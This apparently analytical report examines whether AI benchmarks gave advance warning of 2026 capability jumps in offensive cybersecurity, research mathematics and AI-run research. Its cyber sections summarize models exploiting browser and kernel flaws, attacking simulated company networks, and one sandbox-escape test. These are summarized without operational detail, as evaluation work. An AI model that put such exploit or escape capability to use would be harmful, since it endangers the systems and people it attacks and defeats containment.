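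The human times are uncertain as well. Experts were timed completing just over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on estimates for the rest. Few experts attempted the six longest tasks. The growth rate seems more reliable, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model before Mythos Preview is left out.

An independent estimate by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organization, appeared just before the announcement. Clark (2026) describes the study in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter dated 6 April. Lyptus used seven existing benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive security professionals. The study's forerunner was a smaller project by Peters (2025), described in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*.

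| Estimate | Success rate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | Five years to mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | Up to November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |

The recent growth rates agree fairly well, and AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software tasks. But the time horizons differ widely. Peters put the best models of mid-2025 at six minutes, while Lyptus put Opus 4.6 at 3.2 hours and GPT-5.3-Codex at 3.1. The increase from six minutes to 3.2 hours is five doublings in about eight months, far faster than any of the estimated trends. Most of the difference is probably due to how the studies measured the horizons. Peters later noted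 that the first study gave each model one attempt per task, took many of its human times from AI-assisted estimates, and had only competition puzzles among its longer tasks.

The computing budget matters about as much. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it ten million tokens instead of two million. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate. A forecaster waiting for the horizon to pass a working day would have seen that happen in February only with the larger budget.

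Before April, these studies supported a fairly confident estimate of how fast models' hacking ability was improving, but only a very shaky one of how capable the models were. The speed of improvement gave defenders reason to hurry, but neither study connected a time horizon of three hours, or ten, to the ability to exploit a modern browser.

### Attacks on practice networks

AISI also runs two *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack instead of solving one puzzle. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and must move from machine to machine. The first range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The second is called "Cooling Tower".

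Resilient Cyber's *the ai cyber capability curve* summarizes AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview, in which the model completed the range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and finished an average of 22 of its 32 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps and never completed the range. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

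With only ten attempts each, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. The step counts are more useful for forecasting. Opus 4.6 would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure, but its average of 16 steps showed that models could already get halfway through a task that none of them could yet finish.

The networks were small and had no active defenders, so success on them shows what a model could do to a poorly protected company. AISI says it is adding defenses. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos Preview also failed some outside tests, including one that required it to break out of a properly configured, up-to-date *sandbox*, a sealed-off area where a computer runs untrusted programs.

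### The tests that could measure the jump

No public exploit test was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic released it to its partners, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Two that were hard enough appeared in May.

The first, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), grades how far a model gets in developing an exploit. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and divides the work into 16 steps. At the lowest steps, the model only has to reach the faulty code. Next it has to crash the program, and at the top it has to run code of its own choosing. Programs check every step, so the grading doesn't rely on a model's judgment. V8 runs with all its normal defenses on, and models get up to 300 turns. They also get the patch that fixed the flaw, so the benchmark tests exploitation,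 not discovery.

Mythos Preview reached the top step on 18 of the 41 flaws. The eight publicly available models could reach the faulty code on nearly every flaw and often cause a crash, but none reached the top step in the main test. GPT-5.5 reached it on one flaw when it used OpenAI's own agent software.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 898 past vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each model had two hours per flaw, with standard defenses off in the main test. A success counts only if a second AI agent judges that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that probably only 60 to 70% of the flaws are exploitable, and Epoch AI assumes 65%, or about 584.

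| Model | Flaws exploited | Share of the 584 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 1% |

GPT-5.5 is far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but fairly close on ExploitGym, and on the Linux kernel it exploited 22 flaws to Mythos Preview's 12. One explanation for the difference is that Mythos Preview's advantage is greatest against well-defended targets, since turning the defenses on lowers ExploitGym scores considerably, though not to zero. The time limit may also matter. Lee and Brumley object that a two-hour limit penalizes models whose provider is slow, and they limit turns instead. Opus 4.7 used only 14 minutes per flaw on average, so its low score may be due more to stopping early than to a lack of skill.

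Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and supplied the transcripts, which the benchmark's makers checked. Anthropic also worked with Wang and colleagues on the results for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The company had an interest in showing its warnings were justified, although ExploitBench's automatic checks leave little room for generous grading.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into a Cyber-ECI, a hacking-only version of its general capability index. In June it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but both start above zero, so both models were probably ahead of the trend.

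Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench, an Anthropic test in which models find and exploit flaws in programs that hold cryptocurrency. Cybench and CyberGym contribute little because Mythos Preview scores at or near the maximum on both. Skeptics who argued in the spring that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview were often comparing scores on nearly saturated tests, or looking at the earlier, weaker version that AISI had tested first.

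A jump that depends so much on new tests calls for some caution, because choosing tasks that most current models fail favors a wide gap between the best model and the rest. SCONE-bench has a further problem, because Cheng and colleagues score it by the value of the simulated thefts. On a version with 12 recent cases, Mythos Preview took $35 million, $15 million more than the next best model, and the difference came largely from a couple of cases that most models could not exploit. AISI's ranges are better evidence because they existed before Mythos Preview, and they also show a clear gain over Opus 4.6.

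AISI and Lyptus have also measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to catch up. Lyptus put the delay at 5.7 months. In July AISI found that, on a set of narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months before it. If open models stay on trend, they should take seven months longer than usual to match a model that is seven months ahead of the trend, or perhaps 11 to 13 months in total. In May Anthropic estimated that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

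### More flaws found, and more people looking

Vulnerability records from real software provide a check on the hacking tests. Epoch AI counted the vulnerabilities rated high or critical that 21 notable organizations recorded in the standard public catalogue. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Organizations often record flaws some time after finding them, so Epoch AI expected the figures to grow.

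The timing fits Mythos Preview almost perfectly, but the new model was not the only change in April. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and OpenAI had a similar program, so organizations were searching for flaws far more than before. If they had spent that much on older models, they might also have found many more flaws. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of old and new models searching the same code on the same budget, which would settle this.

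Curl, a very widely used tool for transferring data, is close to a counterexample. Experts had examined its code unusually thoroughly, and the project had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four more that turned out not to be real. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. But if earlier tools had already found almost everything, even a much better one would have had little left to report. The case therefore shows that older AI tools were good, but it is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was no better.

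Other evidence suggests that models could find flaws well before April. Carlini and colleagues had sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. American government testers used the same model in February to find previously unknown vulnerabilities. The security company AISLE claims some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. But recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

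Companies in Project Glasswing were more enthusiastic than curl's maintainer. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compared Mythos Preview to an elite security researcher, but noted that it did not find entirely new kinds of flaws. Palo Alto Networks said that the latest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. These companies received the model free, and Epoch AI warns against treating them as neutral.

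Carlini and colleagues describe an internal test that is probably the fairest comparison of how well the models find bugs. They ran each model once on about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-level scale. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the first level in 150 to 175 cases and the second in about 100. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at those two levels, at least twice as many as either older model. Only Mythos Preview reached the top level, complete control of the program, which it did ten times.

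This test holds the number of runs constant, though not their cost. It supports Epoch AI's conclusion that the leap was clearest in exploitation, and it suggests discovery also improved substantially. A model that can build an exploit can also use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real and how serious it is, which saves people work. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. However, four of the five reports on curl were false, which fits poorly with the claim of fewer false alarms.

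### What a harder test could have shown in February

If ExploitBench and ExploitGym had been public when Opus 4.6 saturated Cybench, the model would have exploited 15 flaws on ExploitGym and none completely on ExploitBench. Cheng and colleagues report that it was also the first Claude model to make any progress on ExploitBench's middle steps, beyond causing a crash. Those results would have shown that the hardest part was still ahead and that models had started on it, which a perfect score on Cybench could not show.

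The harder tests still wouldn't have given the right date. The Cyber-ECI's trend predicted a model as good as Mythos Preview around November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. An organization that planned for November would have been halfway through its preparations when Mythos Preview appeared, but it would have been preparing for the right capability.

Even after the event, Epoch AI could find no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. CyberGym is large, but its tasks specify which flaw to look for. It is therefore unclear whether models' ability to find vulnerabilities jumped in April or had been improving steadily until Project Glasswing paid for a very large search. The right response depends on which is true. If the model made the difference, restricting access to it gives defenders time, but if the spending did, attackers with a large budget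 could have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale.

A later benchmark, Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), tests whether models can both find and patch security bugs. On 5 November its best score was 80.4%, and the top nine models were within six points of each other. If 80% is near the attainable maximum, the test is already close to saturation. Its combined score also can't show whether a model failed to find a bug or failed to fix it.

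## Mathematics tests and the research proofs of 2026

In the summer of 2025, the best AI systems could win gold medals at a mathematics competition for school students. In November 2026, one of them worked with a mathematician to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Scores on FrontierMath, the main benchmark for advanced mathematics, rose from almost zero in November 2024 to nearly 100% in September 2026.

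### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's model, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that models had struggled with grade-school problems only a few years earlier. Olympiad contestants must write full proofs, but the organizers already have a solution to every problem and expect a gifted teenager to find one within hours.

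Open problems offer no such assurance. In the first big announcement about them, in October 2025, an OpenAI executive wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of open problems left by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In January 2026, Storyboard18 reported that several minor Erdős problems had recently been solved with real help from AI. In February a group of mathematicians published First Proof, ten problems from their own research whose solutions they had kept private. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, credits an OpenAI model with solving five of them.

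AI results on famous problems came next, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives the dates. On 20 May OpenAI announced a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude Fable 5 had found. On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results. Its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten at about $2,000.

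The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can approximate many optimization problems even slightly better than standard methods do. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how strongly waves can concentrate.

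On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on a single line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved the VP≠VNP conjecture, an algebraic analogue of P≠NP, on 23 November.

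The lead times below end on 6 October, but there is a good case for an earlier date. Anyone who thinks one famous problem is enough would choose 20 May. By 15 September, Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, was writing about AI solving Millennium Problems, the seven questions with a $1 million prize for each. He recalled that twenty years earlier, even skeptical colleagues would have called that the time to panic. The file name of OpenAI's Unique Games proof includes the date 23 September, so the proof existed about two weeks before the public saw it.

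### How FrontierMath works

Expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems specially for the benchmark, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

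Every problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or a formula. As Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains, the model can think at length and run Python code, within a limit of one million tokens. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, which earns one point if correct and zero otherwise. Nobody reads the reasoning, so grading takes little work, but a model can earn the point without proving its answer.

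The benchmark originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Since a revision in June 2026, it has had 295 and 43. Epoch AI has published twelve of these problems, including two from Tier 4, and counts only the private ones in its scores, so Tier 4 scores are based on 41 problems.

### Two years of warning or four weeks

When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, Epoch AI reported that models solved less than 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI reported about 25% for o3, one of its first reasoning models. FrontierMath's Tier 4 followed in July 2025, and the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% that autumn, but this was six problems out of 48, so the rise could easily have been luck.

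The big gains on Tier 4 came in 2026. AgentWiki reports 48% for Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating agents, and 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own. In June, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reported 88% for Claude Fable 5 on the revised problems. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6 Astra to the week of 8 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%. With 41 problems, that must mean 40 correct answers, or 97.6%.

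| Event in the scores | Date | Lead time to 6 October 2026 | Lead time to 20 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First movement, original tiers | December 2024 | 21 months | 17 months |
| Tier 4 launches at about 5% | July 2025 | 15 months | 10 months |
| Tier 4 clearly above half marks | June 2026 | Almost 4 months | −1 month |
| Saturation of Tier 4 | September 2026 | 4 weeks | −3½ months |

Scores first rose well before the proofs, whichever date is used for the shift. But in December 2024 a score of 25% showed only that models could now do difficult calculations with known answers. It gave no reason to expect a proof of a famous conjecture in two years rather than ten. Saturation was much more impressive but came too late to be useful, and if the shift happened in May, saturation came after it.

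The most useful warning probably came in May and June 2026, when one model had just settled a famous problem and another then scored 88% on a tier where the best score had been about 5% eleven months before. Together, these results gave about four months' notice of the October release and five months' notice of the Riemann proof. Epoch AI had already thought it likely at the start of the year, when it announced a pilot version of its benchmark of open problems, that AI would soon solve problems that no human had solved.

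Many forecasters expected slower progress. At one point, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave only a 4% chance that the score would reach 90% by the end of 2026, and a 57% chance that it would be between 60% and 80%.

The Riemann hypothesis had a more specific early signal. By 19 October AI had proved a weaker version, and human experts had worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recounts being asked at a dinner on 19 November whether the full proof was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure, since AI had already shown that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the critical line. (Mathematicians had previously known only that the distance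 is less than 1/2.) He saw news of the full proof the next morning.

### OpenAI's access and the faulty problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see some problems and solutions that no other developer can. In Tier 4, it can see 28 of the 48, and the other 20 are held back, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The worry is that OpenAI's models did well because they had trained on the answers, in which case the rise in scores would be weak evidence of better mathematical ability.

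The 20 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see help test whether its access inflated its scores. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, including five of those 20. That is 25% of the hidden problems and 11% of the visible ones, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. The numbers are small, but later scores are stronger evidence. Anthropic had no access, and its Claude Fable 5 still reached 88%. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem. Even if all seven problems that Epoch AI removed from Tier 4 were hidden ones, 13 hidden problems would remain, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of them. OpenAI's access may have helped a little, but it can't explain the saturation.

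The errors are a more serious problem for forecasters. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checking, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Digital Applied reports that the revision raised scores for all models but left their ranking mostly unchanged.

Comparisons between models therefore remained valid, but the old scores would have misled anyone judging how close the models were to a perfect score. Google's 48% was 23 correct answers out of 48 on the old version. About 38% of Tier 4 problems were later corrected or removed. If no system could score on those, Google's system had solved 23 of about 30 sound problems, or 77%. This is the most favorable case, because an error doesn't always make a problem impossible.

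### Checking answers and checking proofs

There is good reason to expect a closer link between tests and achievements in mathematics than in most fields, partly because of how models are trained. Developers improve reasoning models partly by having them attempt problems many times and reinforcing whatever led to correct results. This works best where a computer can check the results. In mathematics, a computer can check a numerical answer and, with Lean, an entire proof. Training, benchmarks and research therefore all reward long chains of reasoning without a mistake. In August, Epoch AI suggested that mathematics might be where AI was furthest along in producing new ideas, but considered it less clear how much such training helps with tasks that are harder to verify.

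The second reason is that a mathematician can use a system that usually fails. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems to get the 372 results. Of those results, 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems. A coding agent that failed 94% of the time would be useless, because someone would have to find its mistakes. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, and one correct proof settles the question for good. A shift in mathematics can therefore come while success rates on open problems are still very low.

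In practice, the checking was not quite so easy. Only 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14. Mathematicians also want more than correctness. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, calls the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Similarly, code can pass every SWE-bench test and still be unacceptable to a maintainer.

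Because FrontierMath asks for short answers, a model may also be able to get a problem right without proving anything. If a problem asks for the number of ways to arrange 30 pairs of brackets correctly, for example, a model can count the first few cases by computer, get 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42, and find the answer by recognizing a famous sequence. This shortcut doesn't work when the task is to write a research proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also distinguishes research problems as requiring complete arguments in specialized areas, where it usually takes an expert to tell whether an argument is correct.

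FrontierMath Erdős, which Adamczewski and Bloom introduced in September, shows how large the difference can be. Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose its 68 conjectures as the most interesting and difficult of those still open in August. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, in a single attempt with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 (revised) | FrontierMath Erdős |
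|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 3% (2 of 68, pre-release version) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 0% |

Most of this gap probably comes from the difficulty of the problems rather than the need for proofs. First Proof also requires proofs, but its organizers had already proved each result with a short argument. An OpenAI model solved about half of the problems in February, when Tier 4 was still mostly unsolved. In a second round, expert referees gave at least one passing grade to AI solutions for 7 of the 10 problems. Lean adds some difficulty of its own, because even a model that finds a correct argument may have to prove standard results missing from Lean's library.

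Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra many more times, often with larger budgets, and it settled five conjectures in all. One of them, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Both 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 are such sets, but the largest number in the second is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this. The whole effort cost over $220,000, but Astra settled two of the five conjectures in every attempt, one of them for as little as $47.

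*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release. That 25% is not comparable with September's score of 3%, because it counts attempts by anyone, with any budget, and includes a newer model's results. But it shows that a score near zero is weak evidence that AI is years from solving most of the problems when each can be attempted thousands of times and needs only one success.

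The benchmarks in this section measure what a model can do alone, not what it can do with an expert, so the Riemann proof fits them least well. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a contrast between Alpöge's months of guided work with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

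### When the test is the achievement

FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved problems, so a model that solves one has produced new mathematics. Epoch AI began it in early 2026 and expanded it to 50 problems in July. Mathematicians proposed problems that they had tried and failed to solve, and a board of editors graded their importance, with "Moderately Interesting" as the lowest level. Because no answers are known, each problem has a *verifier*, a program that checks proposed solutions.

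One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table with 668 rows, filled with 1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can easily check a table by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but mathematicians had tried for decades to find one without success. In August a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude.

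The benchmark gives no advance warning that a particular problem will be solved, because the score rises only when the solution arrives. It can give warning of more important results only if less important problems tend to be solved first. The first solution fits that pattern. Human Progress quotes Epoch AI as saying that it settled a 2019 conjecture in the lowest category, which the two people who proposed it had tried several times to prove. Epoch AI also wanted a fixed set of problems to show how common such successes are, since companies tend to announce their models' successes but not their failures.

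The successes are hard to date because it is not always clear whether to credit humans or AI. In the change log on its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI provisionally credited the Hadamard matrix to AI. A day earlier, it had credited humans with solving another problem, about a symmetry group called M₂₃, because one of the people involved said that nobody could separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", and advised anyone who needs a two-way split to count those cases as AI solutions. An analyst who did not count them as AI solutions could date the same capability shift later.

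The format also excludes most of mathematics. A verifier can check a table of numbers but not a general proof, so the benchmark could not have included the Riemann hypothesis or the Unique Games Conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom report Epoch AI's estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so the benchmark might saturate anywhere between 60% and 90%. Epoch AI has removed two problems because their verifiers were too likely to miss correct solutions. Only OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers. They contain no answers, but they let a company check as many attempts as it likes.

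Epoch AI hopes the benchmark will also show when AI begins to invent new theory. In July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) described even the best AI results as applications of known techniques. Moshkovitz's first impression of the Unique Games proof was that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". If mathematicians agree once they have understood the proof, AI had begun to invent new theory by October, on a problem outside the benchmark.

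## Task length and AI's share of AI research

In 2026 AI systems began doing a substantial share of the research inside the companies that build them. In a September post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same month, reports that agents' total running time overtook the working time of OpenAI's whole research staff around June. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked.

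Neither figure measures research progress. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models, and running time counts an agent that makes no progress the same as one that fixes a serious bug. But both companies' figures put the change between February and August, so the lead times below are measured to June 2026.

Forecasters watched METR's time horizon more closely than any other benchmark. It is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

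| Event | Date | Lead time to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon reaches one hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | February 2025 | 16 months |
| Horizon passes five hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | November 2025 | 7 months |
| Horizon passes a working day (Claude Opus 4.6) | February 2026 | 4 months |
| METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours | May 2026 | 1 month |

The time horizon was clearly rising well before the shift, but the series gave no indication of the task length at which companies would hand research to agents. Forecasters therefore relied on the horizon's growth rate.

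### A trend that got faster

METR first published the time horizon and its doubling time of about seven months in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days so far in 2025.

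METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* update (January 2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

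The differences across a row show how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. Under the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different mix of difficulties. The change down a column is larger and can't come from swapping tasks, so horizons really were growing faster from 2024 onward.

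Fithian's finding that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes suggests another explanation for the acceleration. The frontier crossed nearly all of that range between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, which would have made progress look faster than it was. But Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks only nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a doubling every 3.7 months, entirely above that range.

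In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months on both the old tasks and a set of new ones. This is better evidence than the January figures, because a trend that depended on one set of tasks would probably have changed when METR added tasks that take people much longer. The human times are still a weak point, because in January METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler calculates that counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes would raise models' horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's more skilled testers worked on the harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong, and only METR has the data to check.

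The November update also included open-ended tasks from AI research, and models did much worse on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes an account in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

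Scores on designing tests have risen, though. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Developers can't easily train a model on work where success is vague or takes months to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. The judgment tasks are probably the more relevant test of whether an AI system can run a research program, and they don't yet have a trend to extrapolate.

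### Forecasts based on the trend

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, published a forecast of the longest measured horizon at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, because recent progress might have been faster than the trend. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40.

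Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally because its uncertainty interval was very wide, and relied more on the results for individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. In March, Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

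The revised guess looks much better than the original. Opus 4.6 was released almost eleven months before the end of December, which is enough time for three doublings at METR's November rate. Three doublings would raise 12 hours to 96, or METR's corrected figure of 9 hours to 72. Both results are far above the 80th percentile of the January forecast. Most of the error came from averaging a slow long-run trend with a fast recent one.

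Cotra also doubts that the measure is still very meaningful for tasks that long. A month-long software project divides fairly naturally into parts, whereas two people can't usefully split the debugging of a single failing test. If most long projects are made up of shorter ones, agents that can do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others doing it. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

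At least one forecast was too fast. Greenblatt had seen good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that month, and Opus 4.6 was the first model to pass eight hours, half a year later.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own from a panel he joined in August 2025.

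| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
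| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Like Cotra, he placed his forecasts between the old trend and the faster one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. His FrontierMath forecast was also off because Epoch AI corrected faulty problems, which raised every model's score and which he could hardly have foreseen.

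The largest forecasting error in the review came from AI researchers. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 of them was that AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Problems in about 2054. AI company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

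The review is informal and covers questions that Todd happened to have answered. Its forecasts were least accurate on benchmarks and closer on real-world outcomes. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

### Benchmarks and gaps

For *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast when a company would build a *superhuman coder*. This is a system that can do any coding task as well as a leading AI company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. One of the project's methods, called "benchmarks and gaps", estimates when a benchmark will be saturated, then adds an explicit lead time for everything the benchmark leaves out.

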